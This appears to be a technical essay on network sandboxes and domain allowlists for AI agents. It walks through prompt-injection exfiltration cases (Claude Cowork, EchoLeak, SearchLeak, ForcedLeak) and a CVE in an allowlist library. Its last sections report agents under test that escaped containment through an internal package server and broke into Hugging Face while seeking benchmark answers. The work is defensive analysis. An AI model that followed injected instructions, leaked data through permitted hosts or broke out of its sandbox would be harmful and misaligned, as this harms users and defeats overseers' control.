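A rule can include examples of commands it should and should not match, and Codex tests these when it loads the file. This catches some rules that are broader than intended, but only if the person writing the rule thinks of the right example. Codex may also propose a rule when it asks for approval, and OpenAI advises users to review the suggested prefix carefully. A user who accepts `python` alone as the prefix would permit far more than the command on the screen.

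Codex's default sandbox limits the effect of a mistake. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, sandboxed commands have no network access and can write only in the project's folder and temporary directories. An allow rule removes those limits for matching commands, because Codex runs them outside the sandbox without asking. With a rule that allows `python`, the agent's scripts could use the network and write anywhere the user can.

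## Network access off by default: the Codex and Claude Code sandboxes

A sandbox acts later than a command filter, when a running program tries to open a file or a connection, so it doesn't matter how the command was written. Codex and Claude Code both offer a sandbox for shell commands that allows no internet destinations by default.

### How the operating system closes the network

To open an internet connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel. That makes the kernel a good place for a trust boundary, because the requirement applies to every program, including a Python script the agent has just written.

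On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. Codex starts each command with a profile, a set of rules that the kernel applies to that process. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, which gives a program its own restricted view of the machine and can make most folders read-only and remove network access. According to OpenAI, Codex also uses seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reported that an earlier Linux version of Codex used seccomp to block the network and Landlock, another kernel feature, to limit which files a process could open.

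Any program that a sandboxed command starts inherits the same limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples. A rule that permits Python therefore grants much less access when Python runs inside the sandbox.

OpenAI described an early experimental sandbox for Codex on Windows that changed the settings that programs use to reach the network and replaced common network tools with dummy programs. This would stop most ordinary software, but presumably not a program that ignores those settings and opens its own connection. Only the later Windows version gives complete mediation, because the operating system enforces its isolation and, according to OpenAI, every command and its descendants start inside the boundary.

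### One request through each sandbox

Suppose the agent that is summarising a repository finds an unlisted web address in a comment and runs `curl` to fetch the page.

By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox without network access, so when `curl` requests a connection, the operating system refuses it, whatever the domain. Codex can then ask the user to approve running the command with network access. If the user has turned off approval prompts, the agent must continue without the page it tried to fetch.

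A user can also turn the network on for all sandboxed commands. In Codex's older sandbox settings, that switch alone gives commands unrestricted access. To limit it, the user must also turn on an egress proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through and that can block it. The proxy checks the requested host name against the user's rules. A deny rule overrides an allow rule, and the proxy blocks any name that matches neither.

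Codex's proxy then looks up the name's IP address. It blocks the connection if the lookup fails or times out, or if the address is private, such as that of a server on the office network. An attacker who controls the name's DNS records could change the address between the check and the connection, a technique called DNS rebinding. OpenAI says the check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends additional lower-level controls for anyone who expects such an attack.

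Claude Code always uses a proxy when its sandbox is on. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), traffic can leave the sandbox only through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, which leads to a proxy running outside. The proxy compares the host name with the permitted domains. If there is no match, it blocks the request and Claude Code notifies the user, who can refuse, allow the host once or add it to the configuration permanently. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* also describes a setting that lets an administrator block every unlisted domain without prompting the user. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier rather than the user reviews the hosts.

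In Codex's default setup, the user approves a command, which may then contact several hosts. In Claude Code, the user approves a host, which is narrower, but a permanent approval also covers later commands the user has not seen.

### What a host name leaves out

The TLS protocol encrypts most web traffic, so a proxy that doesn't decrypt that traffic can read the host's name but not the page, the account or the data. Downloading a software package and uploading a stolen password to the same host look alike to the proxy. Claude Code's built-in proxy worked this way as of May 2026, and Anthropic warned that permitting a broad domain such as `github.com` could allow data exfiltration.

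A program can also mislead the proxy about which site it is contacting. In domain fronting, the program gives the proxy the name of a permitted host but puts a different name inside the encrypted request. If the same company hosts both sites, it may deliver the request to the second. An allowlist entry can therefore give access to unlisted sites where the hosting company allows fronting.

A proxy can check more if it decrypts the traffic. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a service that creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox. Programs inside the sandbox trust its certificates, so the proxy can decrypt their requests and apply rules to the contents. It can also add a password or token to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds it. However, a flaw in the proxy is more serious because the proxy handles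 everything in readable form.

Claude Code's web version handles Git similarly. Git has only a limited credential inside the sandbox. Anthropic explains that a proxy outside the sandbox checks that a push is going to the configured branch, then attaches the real token. The proxy can therefore distinguish a test branch from the main branch.

The cloud version of Codex allows network access while it installs a project's dependencies, then turns it off by default before the agent starts. It also removes any secrets configured for the environment at that point. This protects against hostile files the agent reads later, but a malicious package that runs code during installation would still have access to both the network and the secrets.

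### Default settings in late 2026

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Network access inside it | None | No permitted domains at first; the proxy checks each host |
| Where commands can write | Project folder and temporary folders | Project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added |
| What commands can read | Most files the user can read | Most files, including stored credentials |

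OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, describes these choices as conservative defaults that still let the agent do useful work. Blocking the network prevents a command from uploading anything it can read, but also from downloading software the project needs, so those downloads require extra permission. Codex can write inside the project folder so that it doesn't have to ask about every edit.

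Most file reads are allowed by default. Compilers and build tools need libraries and settings stored outside the project, and OpenAI says limiting reads to the project folder would break many ordinary workflows. It acknowledges that commands can therefore read sensitive files elsewhere, such as configuration files containing API keys, which are passwords that programs use.

A user can block particular files, but such a denylist will probably miss some. Both products also support something closer to an allowlist. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature that lets a user permit only the project folder and the system files that common tools need. In Claude Code, a user can block the whole home folder and then permit the project inside it. Either setting is likely to break a few tools at first.

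Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Until someone turns it on, an approved shell command has the same access as the user, and the only protections are command rules and approval prompts. Compatibility may be part of the reason, since Docker, a common tool for running software in containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox. On Windows, users have to run Claude Code inside WSL2, a Linux environment, to use the sandbox.

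Some routes stay open even when the sandbox is on. It covers shell commands but not Claude Code's own file and web tools, which follow separate permission rules. Limiting shell commands to one domain therefore does not limit the tool that fetches web pages. Local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. For these reasons, Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended runs.

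When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. This normally requires approval, and a setting disables these reruns.

Codex gives the agent a separate search tool so that it can look things up while its commands have no network access. By default, the tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, although an indexed page may still contain a prompt injection.

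### Why file and network limits need each other

Both sandboxes let commands read stored credentials, so keeping those credentials on the machine depends on the network limit. Without that limit, an agent under an attacker's influence could read the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and send them over the network.

The network limit in turn depends on the limits on writing files. An agent that could edit `.bashrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs when it starts, could add a line that uploads the keys. The next time the developer opened a terminal, that line would run outside the sandbox with full network access. Similarly, Codex makes the project's `.git` folder read-only because it can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically.

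Unix sockets can create the same problem. A sandboxed program that can reach Docker's socket can send commands to Docker, which runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that allowing this socket effectively gives the program access to the whole machine.

Even with both limits in place, an agent can leave something harmful for the user to run. OpenAI gives the example of an agent altering the copy of Prettier, a code formatter, in the project's `node_modules` folder. Git usually ignores that folder, so the change might not appear when the developer reviews the agent's work. If the developer's editor runs Prettier whenever a file is saved, the altered copy would run outside the sandbox. Making the folder read-only would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from installing packages there. OpenAI relies partly on the model's training to cover such cases.

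Because so many files are readable, permitting the first domain raises the risk to all of them. A password in a forgotten settings file, which previously had no direct way out, could then be sent to that domain if it accepts uploads. It makes sense to restrict reading before permitting any domains, at least on a machine that holds credentials for other systems.

### The 84% reduction in approval prompts

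In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced approval prompts by 84% in its internal use. The company argued that fewer prompts also improve safety, because people who constantly click "approve" may stop paying attention.

The announcement does not state how many developers took part, what tasks they did, how long the comparison lasted or which commands they had already permitted. Claude Code normally asked before most commands at the time, so a team with a long list of permitted commands would probably have seen a smaller reduction.

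Part of the reduction is built into the design, because in the sandbox's auto-allow mode Claude Code doesn't ask before running a command that can run inside the boundary. If Anthropic's developers used that mode, the figure mainly measures how much of their agents' work fits inside the boundary. It suggests that routine coding needs little beyond the project folder and a few domains, although developers at an AI company may not be typical.

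Anthropic said the reduction was achieved "safely", but it gave no measurement of safety. It did not report how many attacks the sandbox stopped, how many tasks failed because a connection was refused, or whether developers read the remaining prompts more carefully. The 84% figure measures only the drop in interruptions, so any argument that the sandbox is secure has to be based on how it works.

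### CVE-2025-66479: an empty list that opened the network

Anthropic publishes the code behind Claude Code's sandbox as a library called `sandbox-runtime`. Its documentation stated that an empty list of permitted domains meant no network access, but in versions before 0.0.16, an empty list allowed network access. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the database entry for the flaw, explains that the library did not properly enforce the network sandbox when the policy contained no permitted domains.

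The mistake was in one line of code, which checked whether the list had any entries. The library used the result to decide whether to start the proxy, which was reasonable because a proxy isn't needed if no domain is permitted. But it also used the result to decide whether to restrict the network at all.

When the list contained `example.com`, the sandbox blocked direct connections and the proxy permitted only that domain. An empty list resulted in neither a proxy nor a restriction, so a user who removed the last domain to make the sandbox stricter would have given its commands access to the entire internet.

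The user would have had little reason to notice, because every download would have worked and there would have been no refusals to investigate. Saltzer and Schroeder worried about this kind of silent error.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by separating the two decisions. The library now restricts the network whenever a network configuration exists, and starts the proxy only if the list has entries. An empty list therefore blocks all outbound traffic. Claude Code has included the fix since version 2.0.55, in November 2025.

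GitLab lists the severity as 2.3 out of 10. The score is based on the assumption that an attacker already has high privileges and can obtain only limited confidential data. A low score is partly justified, because the flaw affected only one setting and an attacker still had to get code running in the sandbox. But an attacker can do that through prompt injection, and the sandbox let commands read most of the user's files. For someone who had chosen an empty list to protect sensitive files, the result could have been much the same as with the earlier flaw that let Claude Code leak a file, which scored 7.5.

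A similar fault would matter more today. Claude Code's list of permitted domains now starts empty, so the fault could affect everyone who has turned on the sandbox but not yet added a domain.

### Empty, missing and malformed policies

The library treated an empty allowlist as though there were no policy, but such a list is a policy that permits nothing. A request should pass only if its destination is on the list. An empty list contains no destinations, so the ordinary check refuses every request and the program needs no special case.

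More generally, removing an entry from an allowlist must never permit a request that the longer list blocked. The faulty library broke this rule when the list went from one entry to none.

A missing policy may mean that nobody wanted a restriction or that the policy file failed to load. The program often cannot distinguish these cases, so it should deny access, as it would under an empty policy, because wrongly refusing access is safer than wrongly granting it. Anyone who wants open access should have to request it explicitly.

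Codex mostly follows this rule. If its proxy is on and the user has not set any domains, the proxy blocks all external destinations. According to OpenAI, if the file section of a permission profile is missing or empty, access stays restricted and Codex displays a warning. Open access requires an explicit choice, such as a wildcard that permits every public host or a profile called `danger-full-access`. The exception is the older network setting, which gives commands unrestricted access if the user turns it on and leaves the proxy off.

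Other products handle a missing list differently. Cloudflare's service blocks unlisted hosts by default only once a developer has set the list of permitted hosts. The announcement does not specify whether an empty list counts as set, the same ambiguity that caused trouble in Anthropic's library. Docker avoids this ambiguity by having the user choose a "deny" policy in one setting and name the permitted hosts in another, so an empty list under that policy can only mean that nothing is permitted.

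A malformed policy needs stricter treatment, because skipping the damaged part can widen access. Suppose a policy allows every subdomain of `example.com` except `uploads.example.com`, and the line with the exception has a typo. A program that skips that line will allow connections to `uploads.example.com`. Skipping a faulty allow rule would only block connections the policy was meant to allow. Since a program may be unable to tell which kind of rule the damaged line was, it should reject the whole policy and keep the network closed until someone fixes the policy.

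The same applies to misspelled setting names and to references to things that don't exist. Codex lets one permission profile build on another and rejects a profile that names an unknown parent. If it ignored the reference, any deny rules in the intended parent would not apply. An error message should also identify the problem, because users who see only unexplained network failures may turn the sandbox off.

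Tests for these faults have to attempt real connections from inside the sandbox. Checking the configuration is not enough, since an empty list in the faulty library looked exactly as the documentation said it should. A reasonable set of tests would be:

- With an empty list, try to contact a public test server. The connection should fail. This test would have caught CVE-2025-66479.
- Permit that server and try again, then try a second server that is not on the list. Only the first connection should succeed. The success confirms that the earlier failure was not just a broken network.
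- Repeat the first test with the list missing, with a misspelled setting name, with text where the program expects a list, and with a file that ends halfway through. Every connection should fail.
- Generate many different lists and remove entries one at a time. No removal should make a new destination reachable.
- Run a program that ignores the proxy settings and connects directly to a numerical address, then have another program start it. Both attempts should fail.
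- Stop the proxy while a command is running. New connections should fail.

The faulty library would have passed the second test, so a team that tested only a typical list of one or two domains would have missed the fault.

Codex includes a command that runs any program under its sandbox, and on macOS it can also log what the sandbox blocked. GitLab, whose agent platform uses Anthropic's library, recommends testing the rules with an agent run whose output shows whether they were enforced. A run can finish normally even if the sandbox failed to start, so finishing doesn't prove that the sandbox was working. Teams should repeat these tests after each update, since a new version can change what the same policy file permits.

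## Data leaks through permitted domains: Claude Cowork, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce

A sandbox that passes all of these tests blocks every unlisted destination, but data can still leave through a listed one. In 2025 and early 2026, researchers demonstrated this in three widely used products. Each allowlist worked as configured. In Claude Cowork, many customers shared the permitted host. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a permitted host relayed requests to other addresses. In Salesforce Agentforce, a permitted domain had expired, and anyone could buy it.

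### The Claude Cowork leak

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access the folder the user selected and little else on the disk. Willison (2026) explained in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork allowed outbound web traffic only to a list of domains, to stop injected instructions from sending the user's data away. The list included `api.anthropic.com`, the address through which programs use Anthropic's models, because Cowork cannot work without it.

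PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. In its demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents and then uploaded a file that seemed to contain instructions for analysing them. The file also contained hidden instructions for Claude to upload the largest document to Anthropic's file storage service with the attacker's API key. Uploaded files go to the account that owns the key, so the attacker received the document, which contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. No step required the user's approval.

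This demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. In a test with a different scenario, PromptArmor got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to send out customer records the same way. Anthropic had advised users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it was unfair to ask this of people who don't program.

Anthropic already knew about the flaw. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in Claude's chat product in October 2025, as Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes. That product's default network setting was "Package managers only", but the first entry on its list of allowed domains was `api.anthropic.com`. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its security programme. Five days later, it confirmed that such reports were in scope and that it should not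 have closed this one. The flaw was still open when Cowork launched about eleven weeks later.

The label "model safety issue" suggests that the model should have refused the injected instructions. Rehberger found that Claude often did refuse, because a visible API key looked suspicious, until he disguised the instructions among harmless code. These refusals made the attack less reliable, but the network rule would have allowed every attempt.

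### What the entry permitted

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a Cowork data leak in which "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company's engineers had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. They now suggest treating each entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function reachable through it. The entry for `api.anthropic.com` was presumably meant to let Cowork run the model, but it also let Cowork upload files to any Anthropic account.

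Many common allowlist entries have the same problem. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) cites npm's package registry, which coding agents need for installing JavaScript software, but where anyone with a free account can publish a package. An attacker could therefore make an agent publish stolen data there. GitHub accepts public uploads from any account holder. `docs.google.com` holds a company's documents but also hosts Google Forms, and an attacker can create a form that collects whatever the agent submits. A developer might add a wildcard such as `*.amazonaws.com` to reach one storage folder, but it also covers storage that any Amazon customer can rent.

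An entry for the code host therefore lets the agent that summarises a repository do more than read issues. If an injected instruction supplied a stranger's credentials, the agent could upload the developer's private files to that stranger's repository. Limiting the developer's own token would not prevent this, because the agent would be using the stranger's credentials.

A list of permitted domains still stops simpler thefts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic notes that the model had little basis for refusing, because the instructions came from the user. Restricting network access to a list of domains that left out the outside address would have blocked all 24 attempts. The same kind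 of restriction was in place in the Cowork case but didn't prevent the leak.

### Why the repair had to sit inside the virtual machine

Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's token for the current session. It rejects any other key, even one nobody has reported as malicious. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address. Rehberger had proposed much the same rule in October, that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

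Anthropic runs the servers that receive every upload, but it could not have recognized the theft from the request alone. The request had a valid key and contained a normal file, and customers routinely upload files to their own accounts. The upload was a theft because it came from a Cowork session belonging to someone other than the key's owner. Anthropic could have blocked the attacker's key once somebody identified it, but that would have been a denylist, which an attacker can evade by opening another account.

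The servers also could not have relied on Cowork to label its own requests. A program under an attacker's influence would omit the label, and its request would again look like one from any other customer. A component between that program and the network would have to add the label to every request, and like the proxy, it would have to run on the user's machine.

The original network filter was close enough to the source, but it checked only the host name. Its replacement has to decrypt and inspect the request itself. A check needs to run where the information it depends on is still available, and enforcing the rule "only this user's account" requires identifying both the session that sent the request and the key it contains.

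The proxy's position inside the virtual machine is a weakness, because the proxy presumably would not survive an agent taking full control of the machine's operating system. According to Anthropic, two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms sit outside that system and would survive. The repair also covers only Anthropic's API. Rehberger suspected that other domains on the default list allowed similar leaks, and each would need its own account rule.

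Those rules need continuing maintenance. Services identify accounts in different ways, such as in a header, the URL path or a subdomain, so someone has to write a check for each service and update it when the service changes. Someone also has to issue and revoke the session tokens. The rules will also block some legitimate requests, such as when a developer asks Cowork to test a program that uses the developer's own Anthropic key.

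### EchoLeak and hosts that relay requests

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails, files and chat history. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how a stranger could steal that material by sending the employee an email, without the employee clicking anything (CVE-2025-32711). When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email made Copilot include an image in its answer, with private data in the image's address. The browser requested the image automatically and sent the data with the request.

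Microsoft had three defences against the attack. A classifier looked for injected instructions but missed an email that read like a message to a person. A filter removed external links and images from answers but did not recognise an alternative way of writing them. The third defence was a content security policy, an allowlist that tells the browser which hosts a web page may load images, scripts and other material from. This policy stopped the browser from loading an image from the attacker's server.

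The image allowlist that Ravia reproduces had 29 distinct entries, 11 of them wildcards that covered every subdomain of a domain. Another 14 lines were duplicates, which suggests that someone merged lists without reviewing the result. One wildcard covered Microsoft Teams, which has a preview service that fetches any web address it receives. The attacker could put the address of their own server, with the stolen data attached, inside a request to Teams. The browser contacted only Teams, which was on the list, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server. The researchers had already found a similar relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it required the victim to accept an invitation.

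Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the flaw became public in June, and said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, reports two changes. Copilot now strips alternative links and embedded images from incoming external content, and organisations can reportedly keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's answers. Excluding those messages makes Copilot less useful, since a customer's email may hold the answer an employee needs. The changes make it harder for an attacker to influence an answer, but they don't remove any relay from the image allowlist.

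Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another leak from Copilot's enterprise search, this time after one click on a link to Microsoft's own site. Bing's image search fetches pictures from addresses that users supply, and Bing had been on the image allowlist since at least the EchoLeak research. Copilot neutralised images only after it had completed its answer, when the browser had already loaded them. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it. Varonis advises companies to review every permitted domain that fetches addresses supplied by users.

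Allowing only specific paths on each permitted host would have stopped these relays. The page needed images from Teams and Bing, and a content security policy can limit an entry to the folder that holds them. Restricting request methods would not have helped, because loading an image and calling either relay both use GET. Method restrictions are more useful for services such as package registries, where downloading uses GET and publishing uses a different method.

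Path rules take more upkeep than host rules because product teams move images and add features. When images move, some stop loading until someone updates the policy, and whoever maintains it has to know which of the company's many services can relay a request. A wildcard avoids this work, but it does so by permitting even services that haven't been built yet. Path rules also don't fully apply to redirects. When a permitted address redirects the browser, the browser checks only the host of the new address, so the redirect can lead to a path on a permitted host that the rule doesn't allow.

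Reddy and Gujral suggest a signed media proxy instead. The browser would load images only through this proxy, which would require each address to carry a signature valid for a particular path and a limited time. An address that the model made up would have no signature, as long as the server signed only addresses it chose itself. If it signed every image in the model's answer, it would sign the attacker's too. Their table rating such defences is theoretical, and its tick for a strict content security policy holds only if the policy allows no relays. Microsoft's policy was also an allowlist, and it included at least three relays.

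OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the host. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT automatically fetches an address only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that address on the public web. The crawler would almost certainly not have found an address containing a user's secret. If it hasn't found the address, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI chose this approach partly because trusted sites often redirect visitors elsewhere, and partly because strict lists of sites produce too many warnings.

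This rule would probably have stopped EchoLeak, because the stolen data made the image's address unique. It would not have stopped the Cowork leak, where the data was in the uploaded file and the address was the same for every customer. The rule also needs an up-to-date index of the web, and it still produces warnings for new pages and private links. An agent's choice among public addresses could also reveal a little information, though far less than an address containing the data.

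### ForcedLeak and the domain that expired

Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies build agents that work with their customer records. Many companies also use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead, a public form whose entries become sales leads. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the security company Noma put hidden instructions in the form's description field. When an employee asked an agent to process the lead, the agent also followed those instructions by collecting data from other records and putting it in the address of an image. Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak and rated its severity 9.4 out of 10.

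The image had to come from a host on Salesforce's content security policy. One entry was `my-salesforce-cms.com`, according to Noma, as quoted by Salesforce Ben. Salesforce had let the domain's registration lapse, and anyone could buy it for about $5. The buyer would receive every request that the policy allowed to that domain. Unlike the Teams and Bing entries, this one may have been safe when it was added. Reviewing an entry can lower the chance that it is exploitable, but ForcedLeak shows that the chance can rise again later even if nobody edits the list.

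Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce bought back the domain and, on 8 September, began requiring administrators to approve the external addresses that agents generate or call by adding them to a list called Trusted URLs. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates the public disclosure to 25 September. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that, in the Salesforce web app, Agentforce now replaces untrusted addresses, including those inside HTML and style instructions, with a marker before the answer appears. The browser therefore doesn't request them. The replacement protects the displayed answer but not the tools an agent can call, which need their own limits.

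Buying back the domain closed this leak, and the new rule blocks attackers whose domains nobody has approved. But ForcedLeak used a domain that was already on an allowlist. Customers now keep their own allowlists, and a supplier's domain on one of them can expire just as Salesforce's did.

Setting each entry to expire on or before the day the domain's registration ran out would address the cause. An expired entry would fail closed, and an employee would probably report the missing image. Someone could then confirm who owned the domain and renew the entry. For its own domains, Salesforce could have compared the policy with its list of current registrations.

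Confirming that an outside company still owns a domain takes more care. Commonly, the owner is asked to publish a code in the domain's public records. The code must be new each time, because a buyer could copy an old one from those records, and it must go to a contact already known to the company running the check. Even then, the check confirms only who controls the domain, so it would not detect an attacker who had taken over the service running there, as happened in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

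These checks would add work to a list that is already laborious to maintain. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators had to add every external feedback form, knowledge base and image host that their agents used, or the links would stop working. Each entry applies to the whole organisation, so an address approved for one agent becomes available to all. With 200 entries and a yearly review, an administrator would check about four a week. Many would probably renew entries without looking, and the expiry date would then protect only against forgotten ones. It would still have stopped ForcedLeak if nobody was using the old domain.

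Salesforce lets administrators use wildcards to save time, but PromptArmor advises against wildcards that cover sites where strangers can post material. An exact address can also be risky. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* gives `https://docs.google.com` as an example entry, and anyone can create a Google Form on that host. An administrator can reduce the risk by not permitting images from such a host, so that the browser does not contact it automatically, but a person could still click a link that carries data.

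### What browsers learned about allowlists in 2016

Web developers faced this problem long before AI agents. Content security policies became popular as a defence against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs their own script in someone else's web page. Developers listed the hosts a page could load scripts from, and the browser blocked scripts from any other host.

Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, measured how well script allowlists worked. They searched about 100 billion web pages and found 26,011 distinct policies on roughly 1.68 million hosts. Of the 15 domains that developers most often permitted as script sources, 14 offered at least one function that an attacker could use to bypass the policy. Some returned a script containing text from the request, so an attacker could write part of that script. As a result, attackers could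 bypass the script allowlists in 75.81% of the distinct policies.

The study's best-known figure is that 94.68% of the policies that tried to restrict scripts were ineffective. That total includes other mistakes, such as permitting any script written directly into the page, so 75.81% is the better measure of how often allowlists fail. Neither figure measures the chance that an agent's allowlist leaks data, because running a script and receiving stolen files require different functions. But 14 out of 15 is far higher than the 2% chance per entry in the earlier model.

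The study proposed that developers stop listing hosts for scripts. Instead, the server creates a new random value, called a nonce, each time it sends a page, and attaches it to each of the page's own scripts. The browser runs only scripts with the right nonce. An attacker who injects a script cannot guess the value, so the browser blocks the script even if it comes from a popular host. The study also proposed a setting called `strict-dynamic`, which lets an approved script load others without a list of their hosts. Browsers adopted it, and Google now recommends policies based on nonces, or on hashes that identify a script by its exact contents. Developers have to rewrite older pages that mix scripts into their HTML.

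A nonce on a script works roughly like the session token on a Cowork request, since both show where something came from without relying on a host's reputation. But browsers do not apply nonces to images, so a page can restrict images only by where they load from. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ForcedLeak all sent data out in image requests.

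## A permitted service as the way out: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a package server on OpenAI's own network that they were permitted to use. The server had an internet connection, which the agents lacked, and they used it to reach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The leaks from Cowork, Copilot and Agentforce went through permitted domains but did not require breaking into them.

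### The test environment

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, so containment depended heavily on the network.

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes the setup. Each workload (a training or evaluation job) ran in its own container with tools such as a shell and Python. Network rules were separate from the container and varied by workload. Some workloads were supposed to have no internet access or tools. Others could install software packages, or read web pages through an internal service called WebCache.

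Containers got their packages from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted internally, and did not contact public package registries directly. Artifactory kept copies of packages and could download more over its own internet connection. Many workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" because the agents could use the network only to install packages through this one service. The description was reasonable, since under the earlier model of allowlists, a list with one entry is about as safe as a list can be, and OpenAI itself ran the service. SiliconANGLE (2025) had reported a year earlier that, to help protect its intellectual property, OpenAI was taking a "deny-by-default" approach to internet connections in its internal systems.

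### What the network rules refused

The rule against direct connections worked. On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed files from Google Drive to complete a spreadsheet, but the network blocked the connection. On 9 July, an agent took full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked that connection too, presumably because they ran outside the virtual machine.

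The models then used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the permitted service, to reach the internet, and from there broke into Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time, an internal team notices disallowed internet access |
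| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | Agent activity crashes Artifactory; OpenAI discovers the takeover and rebuilds the service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
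| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 to 21 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, connects it to Hugging Face and discloses its own role |

The agents were looking for answers to the benchmark, which included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials.

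The rebuild in early July was OpenAI's best chance to prevent this. The company removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the parts of Artifactory known to be vulnerable and restricted the kinds of request agents could send. On 6 July, the rebuilt service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, but agents found another way through less than two days after the rebuild.

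Those repairs dealt mainly with known flaws, so they had the weakness of a denylist. Artifactory was still connected to the internet, and any undiscovered flaw could expose it, of which there were several. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) cites JFrog's notes for a later release, which list eight separate vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July response to the outage also did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although a team had seen signs of it in late May. If they had known that agents had been reaching the internet through Artifactory for six weeks, they might have disconnected it instead of patching it.

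### Transitive reach

An allowlist names the services that a workload may contact, but those services have connections of their own. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that if a workload can take over a permitted destination, it can also reach whatever that destination can reach. This is transitive reach. If A can reach B and B can reach C, then A may be able to reach C, even though C is not on A's allowlist.

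A network can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from one system to another wherever the rules allow a connection. Here is a small invented example:

- workload → package service, log collector
- package service → internet, login service
- log collector → log storage
- login service → cloud control panel

The workload's allowlist has two entries, the package service and the log collector, but through them the workload might reach six systems, counting the entire internet as one. The package service connects to the internet and the login service, and the login service connects to the cloud control panel. The log collector connects to log storage.

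The reachable set is a worst case because it assumes an attacker can take over or misuse every service along the way. Suppose the attacker succeeds at each service with independent probability q. The attacker then reaches the internet with probability q, because only the package service stands in between. Reaching the control panel requires getting through two services, so its probability is q². At q = 2%, these probabilities are 2% and 0.04%, which an administrator might reasonably accept. At q = 90%, they are 90% and 81%, and the two-entry allowlist gives almost no protection.

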